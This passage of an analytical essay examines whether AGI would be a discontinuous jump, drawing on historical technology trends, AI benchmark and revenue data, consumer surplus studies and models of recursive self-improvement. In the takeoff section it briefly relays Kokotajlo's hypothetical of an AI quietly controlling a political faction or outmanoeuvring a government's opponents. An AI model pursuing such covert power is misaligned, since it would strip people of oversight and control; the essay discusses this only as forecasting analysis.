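Some jumps began a period of faster progress. Fifteen of the trends changed pace sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them a change of pace coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If this pattern holds for AGI, the first AGI's lead over earlier systems would be only part of what AGI adds, because later versions would also improve faster than the intermediate systems would have.

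### Whether AGI is a special case

In 2018, before most of this work was complete, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examined whether a jump in progress was more likely for AGI than for other technologies. It considered arguments based on human evolution, AI that improves itself, and what happens when a new product arrives. It found none of the arguments convincing but left the question open.

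One such argument is that copying software costs almost nothing, so the first AGI could soon become millions. AI Impacts replied that this is true of every program. A new audio player can spread to every computer in the world, but it replaces one that is only slightly worse. Copying makes a jump bigger if AGI is already far better than earlier software, but it can't create that difference.

Another argument is that a new kind of machine can start at a high level. The first aeroplane had a 40-foot wingspan, and nobody built a series of smaller ones first. AGI might likewise start high on something important. AI Impacts answered that when a goal is important, people have nearly always been working toward it already. For example, they have been improving their ability to turn resources into profit for centuries. If AGI suddenly transformed the economy, that ability would jump too, and such jumps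 are rare.

The argument from uneven skills bears more directly on value. To replace a person, a machine must be good enough at every part of the job, and by then it will be far better at some parts. A self-driving car safe enough for all roads may be superhuman at noticing bicycles, so cycling could become much safer all at once. AI Impacts replied that people can usually use a new technology alongside the old one first. A car that watches for bicycles while a person drives would bring much of the benefit before cars could drive themselves.

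The assessment relied on a base rate of jumps that it called "extremely low". At the time, AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. After the larger study, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. The case for expecting AGI to arrive smoothly is therefore somewhat weaker than it was in 2018.

Critics also object that young technologies jump more than mature ones. The first aeroplanes to fly more than a few kilometres were an abrupt advance, whereas airliners now improve a little each year. If AGI needs a few new ideas, it will be a young technology when it arrives, and the smooth progress of existing AI will be a poor guide to it. The ten events give this some support, since six were among the first of their kind: the pyramid, both cables, the bomb, the missile and the superconductor. But if developers can reach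 AGI by enlarging and adjusting existing systems, AI is already fairly mature. A jump would then need another cause, such as a sudden rise in spending, and anyone predicting that would have to explain why nobody spent the money earlier.

### Recent AI models

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations to help them secure their software. It described the model's hacking skills as a leap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked this against the public evidence by combining about fifteen benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into one scale. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model writes exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, rather than how well it finds flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to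 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if used as heavily. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one more minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

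Epoch AI also rates models on a general scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen by about 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. None of the 13 models that set a record on the faster trend was more than about six weeks ahead of it. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was two weeks ahead. These figures make progress look a little smoother than it was, because Epoch AI fitted the trend line to those same 13 models.

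The reasoning models look like a jump against the older trend. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, when the trend line for earlier models stood at about 134.3. That lead equals about 16 months of progress at the older rate, but o1 was only six weeks ahead of the newer trend line. Like the Pyramid of Djoser, it came near the start of a faster trend, so the size of the jump depends on whether one measures it against the older trend or the newer one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration on the general index to April 2024, before o1 existed, and puts it at 90 per cent.

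By mid-November 2026, the newer trend reaches about 168, and Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for the next record runs from about 164 to 174. A new model would have to be about five months ahead of the trend to exceed that range, so a smaller jump would be hard to tell from ordinary scatter.

AI Impacts' minimum of ten years is of little use here because even AGI could arrive without a jump that large. A ten-year jump on this index would be about 140 points, and only 108 points separate Fable 5 from the weakest 2023 model on Epoch AI's list. Seven months is significant at the general index's current pace, since it is the difference between GPT-5 and the record-holder of March 2026, even though the table of past jumps includes some of thousands of years.

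A second measure uses the length of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task that an AI model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR, which evaluates AI models, uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Length here indicates difficulty, and the model usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

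According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on METR's previous set of tasks. If a new model quadrupled the horizon overnight, it would be 262 days ahead of the trend by the first figure and 330 by the second, a difference of more than two months due only to the choice of tasks.

### How a measure can create or hide a jump

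The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was a 351-year jump in the speed of crossing. But in the airspeed record between 1903 and 1976, AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years, which came in 1956. Aeroplanes were getting faster fairly steadily, and their progress looked abrupt only in the record for crossing the Atlantic. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a jump of more than 2,000 years in the speed of sending a 140-character message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

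How big an advance a recent model seems to be also depends on what one measures. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the general index. It set a record of 170 on the mathematics version but scored only 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A mathematician and a programmer could reasonably disagree about whether it was a big advance.

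Mythos Preview's measured improvement also depended on the kind of test. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and "significant improvement" on simulated multi-step attacks. This fits the earlier example of 100-step projects, in which small gains in reliability had large effects.

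Tests also become too easy. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. A better model then can't score much higher. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked about equal at first, partly because both scored close to the maximum on the tests people used to compare them, but harder tests later showed a gap.

METR has the same problem with long tasks. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A model with a time horizon of 160 hours would be more than a year ahead of one at 16, but METR could not reliably measure the difference with those tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no CoT time horizon* reports a similar problem with tests of what models can do without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 tests, while GPT-5.5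 did so on 4, so the usual curve no longer fitted well. The testers added ten made-up results for longer tasks to get even a rough estimate.

Companies' release decisions can also distort measurements of progress. Epoch AI had to distinguish an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, from the much stronger version that outside organisations received in April. Some sceptics had seen results only for the early version. METR publishes results only for models that are already public, sometimes long after it starts testing them, so its trend can lag behind what companies have built.

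Suppose a company improves its models at a steady pace and releases each one eight months after finishing it. Then it releases a model after only one month. Outsiders see a jump of seven months, although the research has not sped up. If they take the jump as evidence of a breakthrough, they will expect the next model sooner than it will arrive. The jump is still real for users, because they get seven months of progress in a day.

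### Why a jump in score may not be a jump in value

Years of progress measure how much AI's capability has increased. The value of that increase depends on how steep the value curve is at that point. The atomic bomb, for example, was a huge jump in energy per weight, but it did not clearly make explosions cheaper. Its military value came largely from fitting so much destruction into one aircraft. A steady gain can also be worth a lot if it takes AI past a threshold. TheZvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview was not a break in the trend, given the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models. He still thinks it crossed a threshold beyond which AI's hacking skills are frightening.

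Paid work gives a more direct comparison. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural designs, animations and web apps, to a standard a paying client would accept. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 per cent of them. Claude Fable 5, released 12 days later, completed nearly twice as many, 15.8 per cent, although it was only two weeks ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's general index. GPT-5.5 scored about a point higher than Opus 4.8 on that index but completed only 6.3 per cent of the projects.

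Benchmarks leave out much of what makes work valuable. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. METR found that AI agents do much worse when every part of their work has to be good than when it only has to pass automatic tests. It also likens its human completion times to those of a new employee or freelancer, since someone who already knows a project would often finish sooner.

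*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do in their jobs. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its general index. When correcting a model's work takes as long as doing the job, even the best model on the index is worth little. A slightly better model that needs no correction could be worth an employee's whole salary.

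## Measuring what existing AI has already delivered

Test scores don't measure how much good AI has done so far, because an employer may get little use from the model with the highest score. Company revenue, surveys of users, studies of people at work and statistics on total output are better measures. Each leaves out a large part of the benefit, and some of them overlap, so adding them would count some gains twice.

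### What AI companies earn

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a newspaper report cited in Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). That was roughly the same as two months earlier and a fifth below the company's expectations. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year before, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, it would take in $68 billion a year. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the two companies' combined revenue had reached $100 billion a year by July. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, had expected $90 billion by the end of December.

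The two companies' combined $118 billion is only about a tenth of 1 per cent of world output. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) gives US output in 2024 as about $29.3 trillion. That is about a quarter of world output, so the world total is somewhere near $117 trillion.

Annualised revenue is an informal measure in which a company scales up its revenue from a short period, such as a month, to a full year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it does this, but Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that it combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. For a fast-growing company, the result is much higher than actual sales. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue scales up to $68 billion a year, but the growth rates in Nolan's article imply that it sold only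 about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

Dividing revenue by world output is also a slightly unfair comparison, in both directions. World output counts only the value each business adds, while an AI company's revenue includes money it passes on to suppliers of chips and electricity. But the $118 billion leaves out Google, Microsoft, the Chinese developers and every firm that builds products on free models.

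Revenue can even fall because customers are paying less. Anthropic told investors that lower prices and discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its customers kept that money, a benefit that is no longer counted in revenue.

### What users gain beyond the price

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they actually pay. Someone who would pay $60 for a month of AI but pays $20 has a surplus of $40. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an estimate by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that Americans gained about $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google had only about $7 billion in US revenue from generative AI that year.

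*What is Generative AI Worth?* provides newer figures from surveys of about 1,500 American adults in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026. Each person answered one yes-or-no question about giving up AI tools for a month in return for money. The average sum people would need rose from $98 to $124.50 between the surveys. Across 115 million adult users, the later figure amounts to $172 billion a year, or about 0.6 per cent of American output.

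The median valuation was $11.40. If every user valued AI at the median, the total would be $16 billion instead of $172 billion. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from a minority who value AI very highly, and a few extreme answers in a sample of 2,000 could change the average substantially.

The method probably overstates the benefit in one way, because people usually demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. A worker might also ask for a lot because colleagues who kept AI would get ahead, but that part of the value would disappear if everyone gave up AI together. The survey also leaves out people who don't use AI but are affected by it, such as a patient whose doctor uses it well or an illustrator who loses commissions to it.

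### From faster tasks to finished software

In most trials, generative AI made people 15 to 50 per cent more productive at particular tasks. That range comes from a review by Fruits and Stout (2026), *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, as cited by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Exceptions include a trial in which AI made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower. The trials now cover programming, customer support, legal analysis, writing and education, according to Rinehart's Senate testimony, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (2026).

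Workers who finish tasks faster don't always produce more. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) considers workers who take the saved time as leisure or spend it on more fulfilling tasks. They may be better off even if their employer sells nothing extra. But when the study accounted for both workers' time and their mix of tasks, relatively few reported a clear gain in satisfaction.

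Programming offers the best evidence on what happens after a task is done, because software records every stage of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of accepted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues check before accepting. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company did not reach its target until the tenth month.

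Not all of the increase can be attributed to AI, because other things changed at the company too. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. By this more cautious estimate, AI multiplied output by 1.46 instead of 2.09. About 12 per cent came as soon as a developer began using AI, and the rest built up with use. The size of the effect is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter statistical methods gave average gains of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

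The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers weren't simply cutting the same work into smaller pieces. The share of changes the company later reversed stayed flat. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent as automatic reviewers took over. The study didn't measure whether the extra code benefited the company's customers.

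Demirer and colleagues followed the work further towards the customer. They combined public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on AI use, covering more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. A comparison with non-users in the same week would have been unreliable, because many of them were probably using AI privately. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, interactive agents, which write code alongside the person, and autonomous agents, which work alone on a task. This is the estimated effect of adopting all three:

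| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. This comparison slightly overstates the gap because only the commit figure includes the effect of autonomous agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that these agents can't release software themselves, so the researchers did not estimate their effect on releases. Without the agents, commits rose by 140 per cent, which is a fairer comparison with the rise in releases.

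People still test, review and release the software, and they have not sped up to match. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This is slightly lower than the 0.3 Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy, so it supports their assumption of strong bottlenecks, at least in software.

Released software is valuable only if people use it. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025 in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores, but has changed little on a fourth marketplace, SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional applications may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The figures also leave out software that firms write for themselves or sell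 to other businesses. The 802 developers work on that kind of software, so their extra output could be more useful than the app store figures suggest.

### Famous proofs and ordinary growth

In mathematics, AI's abilities have advanced far more than any measured benefit. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He adds that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. At its current rate, OpenAI earns the $1 million value of a Millennium Prize in a little over ten minutes.

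This gap has several possible explanations, which differ in what they imply about AGI. Anyone can use a published proof without paying, so part of its value may already exist without appearing in any company's accounts. Another part may arrive later, when engineers find uses for the new mathematics. They could do that without AGI, so this part belongs in the baseline. But if better mathematics is worth little until AI can also run the experiments and build the products, realizing its value will require AGI or a better intermediate system.

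Total output should in principle include every gain that ends in a sale, whichever company makes it. Todd finds no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters expected. A small effect may have begun. Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains in individual studies were not yet visible in national statistics, but he changed his assessment in March 2026 because a large upward revision to the data showed signs of them.

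Investment in AI can also raise output before anyone benefits from using it. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, AI investment now contributes more to economic activity than consumer spending does. This can only be true of growth in output, since consumer spending makes up about two thirds of American output. A new data centre adds to output in the year it is built even if it later stands idle, so an investment boom is weak evidence that AI has improved anyone's life.

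### Christiano's revenue test

In 2023, Christiano proposed using AI revenue to judge whether AI takeoff will be gradual or fast. If it is gradual, he argued, revenue from general AI systems will grow to tens of trillions of dollars a year before economic growth becomes explosive. If it is fast, revenue will be lower when explosive growth begins. He suggested a range from $10 million, about what a team of ten might earn, to $10 trillion, and treated each tenfold step as equally likely.

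The range contains six tenfold steps, and revenue of $100 billion is four steps up. A believer in fast takeoff who accepted this range would have given revenue a one-in-three chance of getting that far before AGI. A believer in gradual takeoff would have been sure of it. Reaching $100 billion is therefore three times as likely if takeoff is gradual:

*factor favouring gradual takeoff = 6 / (tenfold steps still to go)*

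| Annual revenue reached | Share of the range used up | Factor favouring gradual takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | one third | 1.5 |
| $10 billion | half | 2 |
| $100 billion | two thirds | 3 |
| $1 trillion | five sixths | 6 |

A person who began at even odds should now put the chance of a gradual takeoff at 75 per cent, and one who began with a 30 per cent chance of a fast takeoff should lower it to 12.5 per cent. Christiano guessed in 2023 that revenue was about $1 billion a year and would reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner. By Todd's count, it reached ten times that amount in about three years.

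Byrnes objected that his belief in a fast takeoff implied no such prediction. He thought language models were not an early form of AGI, so he couldn't infer from their sales how quickly AGI would change the world once it existed. Similarly, he argued, the law of conservation of energy doesn't predict how fast tritium decays, but that doesn't mean every half-life from a femtosecond to the age of the universe is equally likely. To forecast AI revenue, he would look at what the systems do and how large their markets are.

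Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must expect that other AI won't transform the world first, since otherwise the takeoff would be gradual by definition. Some level of revenue must therefore count against the view. He asked Byrnes where he expected revenue to stop growing, and why $1 trillion should be possible but $10 trillion impossible. Byrnes accepted that his view ruled out an earlier transformation, but not an effect as large as the internet's.

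Byrnes also argued that nobody sensible would have expected AI revenue to stop below $1 billion a year, because translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry and tourists had used poor machine translation since the 1990s. If the range starts at $1 billion, it has only four steps, and reaching $100 billion favours gradual takeoff by a factor of 2. If it starts at $60 billion, the factor is about 1.1. For someone who always expected revenue to stop between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, reaching $100 billion is no evidence either way.

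Christiano was less sure that the early successes had been obvious. He didn't think people could have predicted that a system trained to imitate human writing would handle customer support or help with programming. He also accepted that revenue could never count in favour of a fast takeoff. If one person expects a disaster at the end of the hour and another expects it at a random minute, every minute that passes without one makes the second person's forecast less credible.

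Byrnes seems right about the factor of 3, since that figure depends on giving substantial weight to outcomes that few believers in fast takeoff expected. Christiano seems right that the fast-takeoff view will lose credibility if AI revenue keeps rising, mostly as it goes from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. He also pointed out that someone who expects AGI within a few years can still expect a fast takeoff whatever AI now earns, because there may not be time for revenue to grow another hundredfold.

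### Why output can miss a change in power

Kokotajlo argues that world GDP is a poor guide to both the date of AGI and the speed of takeoff. He cares most about the point of no return, the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would bring about both the point of no return and any acceleration of growth, but the two may require different AI abilities and come after different delays. To accelerate growth, AI would have to do a great many jobs more cheaply than people can. An AI that costs a million dollars a day would be useless for that, but it might be clever enough to control a political faction from behind the scenes.

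Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European expansion. By 1700, European powers ruled much of the Americas, as well as the Philippines and the East Indies, and controlled the world's oceans. World output was still growing at about its old pace, and growth did not accelerate strongly until around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this comparison, since one could find cases that point the other way.

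He gives two hypothetical cases in which Christiano's test, a four-year doubling of output before a one-year doubling, is misleading. In the first, technology takes several years to spread. Everyone can see AI coming and learns from its smaller failures, but output growth jumps from 3 per cent a year to 300 per cent. This counts as a fast takeoff under the test, although people had plenty of warning. In the second, a government uses most of the country's computers to build an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI soon outmanoeuvres the government's opponents but is too expensive to speed up the economy much, so growth rises slowly enough to count as a gradual takeoff.

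Kokotajlo's argument is strongest against using GDP to predict danger or power. As a measure of how much better off people are, GDP misses free services and leisure, but it rightly excludes cures that nobody has received and factories that nobody has built. So ordinary growth in 2026 is good evidence that AI has not yet made most people much richer, but very poor evidence about how much power AI could soon give to a government or a company.

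### What existing models have yet to deliver

The baseline also has to include what today's models would still deliver through diffusion, the spread of an existing technology into actual use.

The backlog of unrealized gains from existing AI is probably large. The Richmond Fed cites a survey in which 55 per cent of Americans reported using AI by August 2025, but according to Todd, people used it for only 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of that year. The company with 802 developers paid for as much AI as they wanted and still needed ten months to double its output. Developers who used AI didn't clearly gain more than colleagues without it after any of three major model releases, though few were still working without it by the last one. Their gains were correlated with accumulated use, which suggests they hadn't yet got all they could from the older models.

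In 2023, Christiano roughly estimated that existing AI could earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year without further progress or new regulation. It was earning about $1 billion at the time, so if he was right, 90 to 99 per cent of its possible revenue was still to come. Nobody can check this now, because better models soon replaced those of 2023.

A forecaster could estimate today's backlog by multiplying the time AI saves on a task by the share of tasks it could help with, and reducing the result to allow for bottlenecks. If AI makes people 30 per cent more productive at a task, which is within the range found in the trials, it saves about 23 per cent of the time. Across 5.7 per cent of tasks, that saves 1.3 per cent of all working time. If existing models could help with 40 per cent of tasks, an invented figure, they would save about 9 per cent. In the GitHub study, only about a fifth of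 the increase in coding activity reached the release stage. If the same were true elsewhere, full adoption would raise output by about 2 per cent.

Another approach is to project adoption year by year. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (September 2025) estimates that AI will raise American output by 1.5 per cent by 2035, nearly 3 per cent by 2055 and 3.7 per cent by 2075. In this projection, growth returns almost to its old rate once adoption is complete. The projection relies on limited early data and predates most of the models in use today, so the true gains could be much higher.

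In the company He and colleagues studied, the heaviest quarter of AI users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5 to 26 per cent, and light users gained nothing. The heaviest users' results may not show what others would gain by using AI more, because the most productive people may choose to use it most. The gain was also about 44 per cent in code started since 2022, compared with an uncertain 12 per cent in older code, so firms with old systems will probably gain less.

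Any forecasting method has to hold the quality of AI fixed, because a projection for 2035 that assumes better models mixes the backlog with what future intermediate systems would add.

The invented example put living standards at 2 if AI stopped at today's models, but these estimates suggest a figure much closer to 1. Suppose existing AI has raised living standards to 1.01 so far and would raise them to 1.04 once fully adopted. If AGI would raise them only to 1.2, as in Jones and Tonetti's calculation for cognitive tasks alone, it would add 0.16 to what existing AI would deliver at full adoption. Measuring from today's 1.01 instead would give 0.19, which overstates AGI's contribution by nearly a fifth. If AGI would raise living standards to 100, the 0.03 difference between the two baselines would hardly matter.

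AGI might also speed up adoption by doing much of the reorganising itself, in which case the time saved should count towards its value. If the 0.03 would otherwise have arrived evenly over twenty years and AGI delivers it at once, AGI adds an average of 0.015 in each of those years and nothing afterwards.

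## Estimating how long intermediate systems will be in use

An intermediate system provides its yearly benefit only from when it arrives until AGI does. If it raises living standards from 1 to 5, using it for twenty years does twenty times as much direct good as using it for one.

Suppose intermediate AI raises living standards to 5 today, and AGI raises them to 100 after *T* years. With logarithmic value, a year at 5 is worth 1.61 more than a year at 1, and a year at 100 is worth 4.61 more. Over fifty years, intermediate systems supply this share of all the gains people receive:

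*direct share = 1.61T / (1.61T + 4.61(50 − T))*

| Years before AGI | Gain before AGI | Gain after AGI | Direct share | Value of AGI one year sooner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.6 | 225.7 | 0.7% | 3.0 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 207.2 | 4% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 16.1 | 184.2 | 8% | 3.0 |
| 20 | 32.2 | 138.2 | 19% | 3.0 |

The last column is the same in every row because bringing AGI forward by a year always replaces one year at 5 with one year at 100. The gain is about 65 per cent of the 4.6 we would get by measuring against today's world. A long wait means people have already received a lot when AGI arrives, but it doesn't reduce what another year of AGI would add. A higher living standard before AGI does reduce it, so if intermediate AI had reached 50 instead of 5, the extra year would be worth only 0.7.

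The result also holds if AGI raises living standards gradually, as long as they reach 100 within the fifty years. Starting the same increase a year earlier still replaces a year at 5 with a year at 100.

The direct share depends on how one values extra income and how far ahead one looks. For a twenty-year wait, it is 3 per cent with linear value and 35 per cent with η = 2. With logarithmic value over a hundred years instead of fifty, it is 8 per cent.

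An intermediate phase can also be short because useful systems arrive late. If AGI arrives in year 20 regardless, but intermediate AI reaches 5 only a year before that, the direct share falls from 19 per cent to about 1. People lose nineteen years of benefits without getting AGI any sooner.

### How AI research can speed itself up

The length of the phase depends heavily on how much AI speeds up its own development. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this as a loop:

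1. Researchers find a more efficient way to train AI. For example, the computing needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026.
2. With the same computers, the company can now train a more capable model.
3. That model does more of the research.
4. The extra research leads to further improvements, although each one takes more effort because researchers find the easy ones first.

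They calculate the strength of the loop by multiplying three quantities:

*loop strength = return on research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms*

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 per cent change in another. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even when the numbers of researchers and computers stay fixed. At 1, progress continues at a steady percentage rate, and below 1 it slows unless people keep adding researchers or computers.

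Suppose algorithms must double in efficiency ten times to get from useful intermediate AI to AGI, and the first doubling takes eight months.

| Time each doubling takes | Years to AGI | Direct share over fifty years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% less than the one before | 3.0 | 2% |
| The same as the one before | 6.7 | 5% |
| 20% more than the one before | 17.3 | 16% |

A modest difference in the loop therefore changes the direct value of intermediate systems about sevenfold.

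### Two estimates of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the loop's current strength. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year, so they set the return on research at 1. They measure capability on Epoch AI's general index, where one point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Gaining a point takes about 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency, so the loop can sustain itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

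The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9 per cent per point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.56.

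If the loop's strength stayed at 0.56, their equations imply that algorithms would still eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without the loop. A nuclear pile can similarly multiply neutrons from an outside source without sustaining a reaction.

The 9 per cent is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. If productivity doubled over the first twelve points and again over the last four, the recent return would be 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. But engineers' work is only part of research, so making engineers faster speeds up research as a whole by less.

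Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI's contribution into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. Many earlier models assume that enough weak researchers can match one excellent researcher. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

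In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates indefinitely only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do slow down the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks. For example, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers and enough computing power to run AI equivalent to 1,000 more can at most double its research, however many tasks AI can do.

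Each condition compares a rate of improvement with the growth of research effort, and the result has to be above 1:

*efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort*

*capability return = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)*

σ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. The work AI does per unit of computing grows about 2.5-fold each year and research staff grow about 2.4-fold, so the efficiency return is 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that people still do. The capability return is 3.45, excluding the part of the trend that comes from extra computing.

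On these central estimates, AI progress would only just meet the conditions for eventually accelerating by itself. Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of the runs. In another 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition failed. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as a probability, because the data are too weak. Estimates of efficiency growth range from about 9 per cent a year to more than threefold a year. Progress accelerated in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

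The two papers disagree less than their headline results suggest. Both put the basic return on research close to 1. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already contributes enough to research for the loop to sustain itself, while Tadepalli asks what happens if past trends continue until AI does nearly all of it. The loop can be too weak to sustain itself today and still become strong enough later.

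### What could slow the loop

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments, one of the obstacles that Cunningham and colleagues consider most important. They cite an estimate that experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs used the rest. If a company can test only fifty of the thousand ideas its AI proposes, an AI that proposes two thousand helps little. But Tadepalli's model also leaves out the chance that AI becomes better than any human at choosing which ideas to test, which could let researchers learn more from the same amount of computing.

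Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose AI is good at improving the code that runs on a company's chips, but the code already runs at half the speed the chips allow. AI can then at most double the code's speed. After that, progress depends on parts of the research where AI may help less.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad acceleration. AI might improve rapidly at work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, but not much at other jobs. Narrow acceleration alone could leave people using intermediate systems for a long time. It could also end that period suddenly if the improved AI found a way to learn new jobs efficiently.

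Chips, money and politics matter too. Better AI earns more revenue, which can pay for more computers, so a company's AI progress can accelerate even if its software feedback loop is too weak to sustain acceleration alone. But local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### How quickly one round can follow another

In many mathematical models of the loop, capability explodes, becoming infinite on a particular date. In the invented case with ever shorter doublings, an unlimited number of later doublings would fit within 40 months. Researchers don't expect this to happen literally, because they expect something the model omits to prevent it.

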